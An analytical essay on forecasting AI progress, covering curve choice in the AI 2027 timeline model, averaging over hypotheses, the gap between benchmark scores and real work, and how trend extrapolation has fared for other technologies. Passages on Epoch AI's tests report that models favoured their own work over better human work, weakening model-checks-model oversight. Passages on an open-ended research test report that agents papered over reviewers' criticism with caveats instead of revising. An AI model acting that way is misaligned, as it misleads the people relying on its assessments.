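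People who claim "extreme uncertainty" about when artificial general intelligence will arrive can still give very different forecasts. Someone who spreads the probability of its arrival evenly over the next 1,000 years gives it a 1% chance of arriving in the next ten, while someone who gives some weight to the views of people at AI companies will put that chance much higher.

This is a good answer to sceptics who think they have no hypothesis of their own. But it treats all the hypotheses as equals, so it can't also be a reason to give the trend the most weight.

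Giving every hypothesis equal weight doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on how someone writes the list. If the options are that progress continues, slows or speeds up, continuation gets a probability of one third. If the list splits slowing into mild slowdowns, sharp slowdowns and complete stalls, continuation gets one fifth, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

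### What simplicity and past use can settle

Goodman himself argued that people should prefer hypotheses whose terms are better "entrenched", meaning that people have used them more often in earlier predictions. "Green" has a long history of such use, which "grue" lacks. By this test, a constant doubling time easily beats one that changes at the end of 2026, because engineers spent decades projecting constant doublings for computer chips.

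Entrenchment doesn't help much with the rivals that forecasters actually propose. People have long used sigmoids to describe the growth of technologies, so a sigmoid like the one Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data is entrenched too. Under Goodman's definitions, if two conflicting hypotheses fit the record and neither has better-entrenched terms, people shouldn't project either. He called this sorting of hypotheses provisional and allowed that indirect evidence could favour one of the two. Entrenchment also describes which predictions people accept, so a habit of drawing straight lines isn't evidence that AI progress will follow one.

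Simplicity gives continuation a more useful advantage, because every hypothesis about a break has to specify a date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the pace will change in the next ten years, and that the change is equally likely to come in any month. Each of the 120 months then has about a 0.4% chance. A decade without a change is 120 times as likely as a change in any particular month, and the chance of getting through the first year without one is 95%. Over the whole decade, though, a change is as likely as no change. The preference for simplicity therefore supports a confident forecast for one year and a much weaker one for ten, but it doesn't justify the initial 50% estimate.

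Simplicity also helps less when the rival curves are equally simple. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, fitted two curves to METR's data, each faster than exponential and each with three adjustable constants. Both fitted closely and almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a time horizon of a few months. An exponential has only two constants, which is a reason to start with it, but METR's data had only 11 points at the time, too few to show whether the third constant was worth adding.

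A trend's past success can rule out some rival hypotheses, such as the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, whose ceiling newer models soon passed. But it cannot favour steady doubling over a curve that has matched it so far and will depart from it next year. To choose between those two, a forecaster has to look at how often similar trends have kept their pace.

### How the choice of curve shaped the AI 2027 forecast

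The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model took METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and extended the trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set that threshold at ten years and a colleague set it at a month and a half.

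The model gave 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, which means one that grows faster than an exponential. Each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months. In terms of the horizon H after t months, it is

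H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

The table compares this with ordinary doubling every 4.5 months. It leaves out the model's further speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Months after the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or five working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

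After a year, METR could not reliably distinguish the two curves with any measurement, but after three years they differ by a factor of more than 150.

titotal objected that the date on which the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. The starting horizon makes no difference, and nor does the threshold for a superhuman coder. A Reddit user tested this by running the model from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and its median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The model also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the forecast. Even the "exponential" option was faster than exponential once the extra speed-up was included.

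titotal drew six curves to show how much freedom a modeller has. Someone could defend each curve as fitting the data, in some cases by giving a reason to ignore the early measurements. titotal endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely.

| How the 80% horizon continues | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
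| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| A sigmoid with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

### What the AI Futures Project conceded and changed

In its full reply in December 2025, the AI Futures Project agreed that many lines fit the data and said it liked this part of the critique. It also accepted that the recent speed-up in METR's measurements was only weak evidence for a superexponential curve. But it thought such a curve had deserved a probability above 45%, for two reasons that don't depend on fitting curves to data.

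One reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no human task would be too long for it. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, an exponential can't describe the whole path, since it never reaches infinity. METR made the same argument when it introduced the measure.

The other reason later doublings should be easier is that the skills they need carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge.

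Even if these arguments are right that the curve eventually bends upward, they don't show that it was already bending in 2025 or that 10% was the right amount. The AI Futures Project granted that growth could stay close to exponential until AI was near the critical level, though it considered this unlikely. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings from his own coding experience, he found the model's curve too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected the large effects to begin at horizons of weeks to months.

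The reply had a better answer about the 15 nanoseconds. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. If we extend the curve backwards using the model's original numbers, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The Reddit user changed the horizon but not the doubling time, which is inconsistent with the reasons for using the curve.

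Checking the model against the past also exposed a bug in how it calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The superexponential curve fitted past measurements much better after the bug was fixed, but the team attributed this largely to luck, since it had not run the model backwards before publishing it. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely each side thinks a model should match past data. Even a perfect match would not have settled which curve to use, though, because the main candidates differed mainly in their predictions for the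 future.

Later that month, the team replaced the model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the old model gave January 2027 with the superexponential curve and September 2028 with the exponential, using Lifland's median settings. The new model, which still used a superexponential curve, gave December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The rest came from slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised settings for the time-horizon trend. So the curve mattered a great deal in the original forecast, but other assumptions also contributed to its early date.

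The new model remained sensitive to the curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead writer, found that switching to an exponential delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. With an exponential in which horizons doubled every four months, the date was 2030. Thomas Kwa of METR noted that changing a single number, which controls the curve's shape, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a simpler model with 8 settings instead of 33, which doesn't use time horizons or allow the superexponential curve. It predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. This is some evidence that near dates don't depend entirely on the disputed curve, but Kwa took many settings from other forecasters' models, so his result is not independent of theirs.

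The team has since reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Revisions in both directions suggest that the team was responding to evidence rather than defending a date.

### Averaging over several hypotheses

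A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can give a weight to each one and combine their forecasts. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The longest horizon starts at 27 hours, and the forecaster gives 50% to a doubling every four months, 30% to a doubling every twelve months and 20% to a plateau. After one year, the three hypotheses predict 216, 54 and 27 hours. The weighted average is

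0.5 × 216 + 0.3 × 54 + 0.2 × 27 ≈ 130 hours.

None of the hypotheses predicts a horizon close to 130 hours, so the average is a poor description of what the forecaster expects. The fastest forecast accounts for 108 of the 130 hours. Averaging the number of doublings instead gives 94 hours with the same weights. If a forecaster gives even 1% to a curve like *AI 2027*'s once it has reached infinity, the average horizon is infinite. Reporting the probability of passing a particular level, such as 100 hours, is more informative.

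| Weights: four-month doubling, twelve-month doubling, plateau | Average of the hours | Average of the doublings | Chance of more than 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 182 hours | 158 hours | 80% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 130 hours | 94 hours | 50% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 95 hours | 66 hours | 30% |

The weights matter as much as the curves, and people can argue about them directly. They can also change them by a fixed rule when new data arrive:

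new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the measurement under that hypothesis.

Suppose METR measures a new leading model after six months. The four-month doubling predicts 76 hours, the twelve-month doubling 38 hours and the plateau 27 hours. Suppose also that about 95% of measurements fall between half and twice the true value, which is similar to METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.5. A measurement of 38 hours would then be about 7 times as likely under the twelve-month doubling as under the four-month doubling, and about 1.6 times as likely as under the plateau.

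| Hypothesis | Weight before | Weight after measuring 38 hours | Weight after measuring 76 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 50% | 14% | 92% |
| Doubling every twelve months | 30% | 61% | 7% |
| Plateau | 20% | 25% | Under 1% |

The average forecast for the end of the year falls from 130 hours to 70 after the disappointing measurement and rises to 203 after the good one. A forecaster who had committed to a single curve would have had no rule for revising the forecast in either case.

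Goodman's riddle still limits what the update can do. Suppose the original 50% consisted of 40% for doubling that continues indefinitely and 10% for doubling that stops after a year. Both predict 76 hours at six months, so the measurement leaves the first four times as likely as the second. Evidence can raise both probabilities, but it can't change their ratio until the predictions differ. Forecasts for dates beyond the first year therefore still depend on the forecaster's initial weights. Other hypotheses, such as a damped trend, in which growth shrinks a little with each step ahead, can also stay close to steady doubling for a while.

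The list can be incomplete. An AI safety researcher commenting on the AI Futures Project's reply thought superintelligence would more likely than not require at least one more breakthrough. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough would take, so including one should make the forecast much wider and early dates less likely. Running thousands of simulations with different settings doesn't help if they all omit the same possibility. Forecasters should therefore reserve some probability for outcomes that none of their curves describe.

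### How much weight continuation can keep

The objection succeeds against a default that puts nearly all the probability on one curve. In the illustrative example, a forecaster who reports only 216 hours has treated a 50% hypothesis as a certainty. To raise that 50% to 95%, they would need evidence that is 19 times as likely under continued four-month doubling as under the alternatives. The lack of proof that the doubling will stop is not evidence of that strength. The same objection applies to someone who is just as sure of a plateau.

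A forecaster can still, by default, give continuation more weight than any other single path, because steady doubling fits most of the record and doesn't require guessing when the trend will break. The extra weight should shrink as the forecast gets longer, since there are more points at which the trend could break. Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Goodman's determines how large the extra weight should be to begin with.

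Lifland thought the superexponential curve was the best available, but in his overall forecast in December 2025 he moved the new model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

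## Whether rising benchmark scores mean rising ability at real work

Most extrapolations of AI progress take two steps. The forecaster predicts that a score will keep rising, then assumes that AI will be able to do a particular job once the score reaches some level. People often leave the second step unstated, but a forecaster who predicts METR's time horizons exactly could still be badly wrong about what AI will do at work.

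A forecaster can give each step its own probability:

A forecaster can estimate the probability that AI can do a job by considering two cases, one in which the benchmark score reaches a given level and one in which it falls short. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each case by the probability that AI can do the job in that case, then adds the two results.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that time horizons will reach a working month by the end of 2028. They think an AI with that horizon would have a 50% chance of being able to do a software engineer's job, and an AI with a shorter horizon a 10% chance. Their overall probability that AI will be able to do the job by then is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If they became 95% sure of the trend, it would rise only to 48%. The past accuracy of straight-line extrapolation is evidence about whether the trend will continue, but not about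 the 50% chance that an AI with a one-month horizon could do the job.

### What a given score lets a model do

If Anyone Builds It, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to illustrate the problem. Perplexity has improved steadily enough for people to extrapolate the trend, but nobody could have worked out from a model's perplexity how well it would play chess without running it. The MIRI researchers think the same is true of more dangerous abilities. Their argument therefore doesn't support scepticism about rapid progress, because an important ability could appear at a lower benchmark score than anyone expects.

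Past benchmarks have also led people to overestimate AI's usefulness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. More recently, hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic professional tasks, which Epoch AI considered the most likely benchmark to give early warning of job automation. GPT-5.2 soon matched industry experts on it, yet AI's effects on the economy stayed small.

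Companies are slow to adopt new tools, so small economic effects don't prove that the models lacked the ability. But a job is more than a set of tasks with clear instructions. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a largely admiring review of Anthropic's newest model, points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Until September 2026, outsiders had little data on how often AI succeeds at the work people give it inside an AI company. OpenAI then published success rates for its researchers' tasks, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared both with the time horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores. The hours in the table follow from Naam's ratios.

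| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | 80% horizon implied by benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted the success rate to allow for broken tools and for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests. This adjustment matters a lot at an 80% success rate. If 15% of requests can't be completed for these reasons, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

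Part of the gap arises because the task times are based on different people. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the area can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's programmers two hours and 40 minutes might therefore take an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes. Naam knows this and replies, correctly, that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if the full factor of ten applied, the unexplained part would be only about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. At METR's latest pace, models would close that gap in six or seven months. If the factor of ten doesn't apply at all, it would take them about a year and a half.

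Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. But in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported, based on the company's own figures, that its agents had become much better at long tasks since March.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
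|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both descriptions can be right. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and fit METR's kind of curve to the figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's latest pace but still fast. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones when success is measured in log-odds, the scale the curve uses.

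These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve extends to tasks much shorter than those in the table. The 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, since Naam made an adjustment and this calculation doesn't. But the calculation shows why two people who require different success rates can disagree about whether the same company's agents are improving quickly.

### What counts as success

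OpenAI's September report gives agents' success rates from January to July on tasks from researchers' everyday work, so the agents weren't all tested on the same tasks. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could make agents look better or worse, depending on how those tasks turned out. The successes also include tasks where people stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

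Success also varied greatly by type of work. In November's figures, it was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

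Averages like these can change without any change in the models. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers switch from giving them 20% monitoring and 80% coding to 60% monitoring and 40% coding, the average success rate rises from 36% to 57%. Researchers could also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed what they delegate. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task are in the same group.

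Company data cover the work that people want done, but the mix of work keeps changing. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Forecasters need both kinds of evidence, and would learn most from a fixed sample of real tasks that a company held back and gave to each new model.

### Work without an answer key

In November METR also tested models on research tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They found improvement on the hard-to-score research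 tasks too. The number of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get better, so it is a poor measure of how fast models are approaching the level METR's staff want.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes another test, in August, that gave agents much longer to work. Researchers with two unpublished papers wrote down the main questions their papers addressed. AI agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access, to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

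The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents' logs show the kind of weakness that a test with a clear right answer can miss, because on such a test the agent soon finds out that an idea has failed.

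Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met, on any task, the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graders marked the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who knew only the index would have expected them to do about equally well.

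None met the standard, but work that is 82% of the way there may still save an employee a lot of time, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, though, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for plans to have models check each other.

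Benchmark designers have also tried to capture this kind of work. AA-Briefcase sets projects that would take weeks and scatters the necessary information across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. In June the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A month later PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported that agents completed about a quarter of the assignments in a University of California, Berkeley, benchmark built from professionals' work.

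A score of 3% doesn't imply that AI is decades away from doing such work. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 84% | 3% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model can be good at every part of a project and still almost never complete the whole. If it keeps improving, its success rate on whole projects can rise very quickly. Extrapolating from nearly flat all-or-nothing scores would therefore be as unreliable as treating a benchmark score as a measure of the ability to do a job.

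### Why scores can run ahead of work

AI companies train models on what they can measure. In reinforcement learning, a program can check code or a proof and reward a correct answer within seconds. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because its results may take months to appear. Tasks that a program can check are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to cover the skills that training improves fastest.

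METR's original paper on time horizons listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin cites these differences to criticize the chart in *Against the METR graph*. Automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The model doesn't have to work or compete with other agents. It rarely has to ration a limited resource, and single mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Many workers spend part of their day on tasks like METR's, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But the differences are still good reasons not to assume that a model with a 40-hour horizon can do a week of someone's job.

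Tests of AI research have similar weaknesses. In a July note on measuring progress by what it costs, METR (2026) observed that benchmark problems often don't reflect research at the leading companies. Most benchmarks either have no human score for comparison or have one only from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours.

Designers also replace benchmarks once models have mastered them. They need new tests that current models do badly on, so scores on each new test start low and have plenty of room to rise. These scores aren't comparable with the old ones. A forecaster who wants a long trend has to combine the separate series, which can change the slope.

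### The data behind the forecasts

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public data up to August 12, 2026, to assess how much this problem affects forecasts that give dates. Costa selected 62 AI systems and tried to predict their abilities from the computing power used to train them. That requires a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for the same system, and only seven systems had both. Of the 27 systems whose weights were private, 19 had no compute estimate. The other 35, whose weights anyone can download, all had compute estimates but no METR time horizon.

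Whether a model has a compute estimate depends on what companies choose to disclose, and the newest private models are the least likely to have one. A line through the seven complete cases can't separate the effect of more computing power from that of better algorithms or training data, even if it looks smooth.

METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Those 52 results share the same tasks and methods, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations of the trend. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 are likely to be off in the same way.

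Costa compared the two versions of METR's tasks using seven systems that METR had tested on both. Each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. This figure would be 2 if the new tasks hadn't stretched the scale. The plausible range, 2.03 to 2.6, barely excludes 2, and with so few systems the amount of stretching is very uncertain. Reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems. Costa also compared MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The estimated slope was about 1 or about 2, depending on how Costa converted the percentages before comparing them.

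A forecast like "AI will reach this level in 2028" depends on a particular version of a test, and becomes hard to interpret if that test changes before then. The sample isn't a complete list of AI systems, and Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible.

### Reasoning from how hard the task is

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, concludes that weak links between benchmark scores and real work favour faster forecasts, not slower ones. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks AI can't yet do at all, he thinks forecasters should work out how hard the task is for any learning system, using the human brain as a guide.

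Erdil's evidence is that people who extrapolated from AI's current abilities often failed to foresee the next new ability. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could specify the rules, shortly before deep learning made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out question answering, programming and mathematics, which Erdil lists among AI's most prominent abilities in 2025.

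Erdil makes the same criticism of an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate multiplies the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share of exposed tasks worth automating (23%), which gives 4.6% of work. Multiplying that by a productivity gain of about 17.6% on those tasks gives roughly 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for better versions of existing chatbots, but says it leaves out everything else AI might learn to do in those ten years.

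Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that the brain can do these tasks with about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a few decades of experience. Companies already have enough computing power to match that. What they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find one is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and that maximum. There are 15 factors of ten in this range. If total computation grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it will cover three of them:

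3/15 = 20%.

Erdil halves this estimate to allow for mistakes in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The calculation doesn't use benchmarks, but it has other weaknesses. The even spread over factors of ten reflects ignorance, and the answer depends on the range chosen. Starting the range at 10²⁶ operations, the low end of Erdil's estimate of past computation, gives 16%. Assuming that 10⁴⁰ operations would always be enough gives 30%. The thousandfold growth in computation is itself an extrapolation. The method is therefore better for showing that new abilities could arrive soon than for predicting when they will.

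Erdil's distinction between the two kinds of task is more useful than the number. OpenAI's agents already complete some four-to-eight-hour tasks, so forecasters have a success rate to extrapolate. METR's staff have not yet seen a useful evaluation designed by AI, so forecasters have no successes from which to calculate a growth rate. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to evaluation design is assuming that the two will improve together.

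### Evidence that real work is improving too

Measures closer to real work are also rising, which is the best reply to Naam. OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, and cost less than a third as much to run, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, which uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected, so customers are evidently finding some use for the models.

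These gains make it hard to argue that only benchmark scores are improving, but they are weaker evidence that AI will soon do whole jobs. OpenAI ran both comparisons between its own models, and customers may pay well for a tool that still needs supervision.

If AI's time horizon on real work stayed 33-fold shorter than on benchmarks and both doubled every 3.6 months, the real-work horizon would reach any given length 18 months after the benchmark horizon. The gap matters more in the long run if the two grow at different rates. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every five months, the gap grows to about 120-fold after two years. Even then, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks would have grown from 2.2 hours to about 60. Naam could therefore be right that the gap is widening, and the work that AI can do could still change enormously.

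### What to specify before using a default

A default forecast needs a trend in the thing the forecaster wants to predict. "AI will be able to do research by 2028" has no such trend to extend, because it doesn't specify the kind of research, the success rate, who judges the results or how much help people may give. A forecaster who predicts research ability from time horizons must also give a probability that a given horizon is enough to do the research, with reasons that don't come from the trend.

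A usable question might be what share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents will complete without help in October 2027, if the task mix and judging method stay as they were a year earlier. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. Adding the same number of points each month gives 85% by October 2027, but an impossible 125% a year later. It is better to extrapolate the odds of success, which have no upper limit. The odds rose from about 0.3 to 0.85, and if they keep growing at the same percentage rate, the success rate will be 84% in October 2027 and 97% a year later.

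That is a reasonable starting point for one year, but it has little history behind it. OpenAI's published record began in January 2026, so by October the trend was nine months old. Gott's formula gives it a 43% chance of lasting another year, compared with 88% for a trend that began in 2019. A forecaster who applies the longer record to the newer trend has to argue that both have the same causes. The rise in the success rate should also slow near the top, because some of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible, however good the agents become.

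## How simple extrapolation has fared outside AI

Nine months of OpenAI's data, or even seven years of METR's, can't show how often trends like these continue. Outside AI, researchers have long records of prices, sales and production. They can pick a past date, make a forecast using only the data up to then, and score it against what happened next. They can repeat this for many trends to find out which default would have done best.

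### The cost of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They took six years of costs for a technology, calculated the average yearly change, and projected it forward from the latest cost. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

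Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in the forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

Individual forecasts could still miss by a lot, and the paper's main result is a formula for how much. It assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock. If K is the typical size of a shock, and the forecaster has m yearly changes to work from, then the variance of the error h years ahead is

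K² × (h + h²/m).

The h term comes from the shocks, which add up over the h years of the forecast. The h²/m term comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the trend. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for h years multiplies the error by h and the variance by h². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

With seven years of data, the variance is 8/7 of K² at one year and 60/7 of K² at five years, or 7.5 times as large. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.7 times as large at five years as at one.

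The real errors were larger than this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for these runs, and the corrected formula matched the errors well. The table gives typical errors as multiples of the one-year error in the same column.

| Years ahead | 7 years of data | 14 years of data | 7 years of data, allowing for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
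| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 |

Forecasts that started from the latest cost were more accurate than forecasts from a line fitted through all the data, especially a few years ahead. Forecasts also improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to 16, the most they tested. This is a reason to be wary of starting the AI trend in 2024 just because progress has looked faster since then.

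Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its cost fell by more than half in an average year, but yearly changes typically deviated from the average by almost as much as the average itself. METR's time horizons have grown even faster than sequencing costs fell. Task lengths and costs are different quantities, but the pattern gives no reason to expect unusually small forecast errors for AI.

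The choice of technologies makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. Among the 13 were crude oil, sugar and nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting from a past date would not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half of the remaining 53 at random made little difference, but that doesn't show how keeping the other 13 would have changed the results.

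Their test used technologies selected for having changed, so a no-change forecast was bound to do badly. The test is therefore better evidence of how large forecasting errors are than of which default is best.

### Damped trends

A damped trend is a compromise between extending a trend in full and assuming no change. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, gave a simple version. If S is the current level and T is the current trend per step, then

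forecast h steps ahead = S + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × T.

The trend continues in full when φ is 1, and the forecast is no change when φ is 0. For values in between, each step adds less than the last, and the forecast levels off at S + T × φ/(1 − φ).

For time horizons, it makes sense to damp the number of doublings rather than the number of hours. The table starts from METR's latest figures, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. The values of φ apply to yearly steps and are only illustrative.

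| Forecast | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Half the trend | 86 hours | 270 hours | 860 hours |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 170 hours | 750 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 220 hours | 1,400 hours | 7,600 hours |
| Full trend | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |

With φ at 0.8, the damped forecast is lower than the full trend by a factor of 1.6 after one year and by a factor of 11 after three. Horizons in the damped forecast still pass a working year in the third year, so someone can damp the trend quite heavily and still expect very fast progress.

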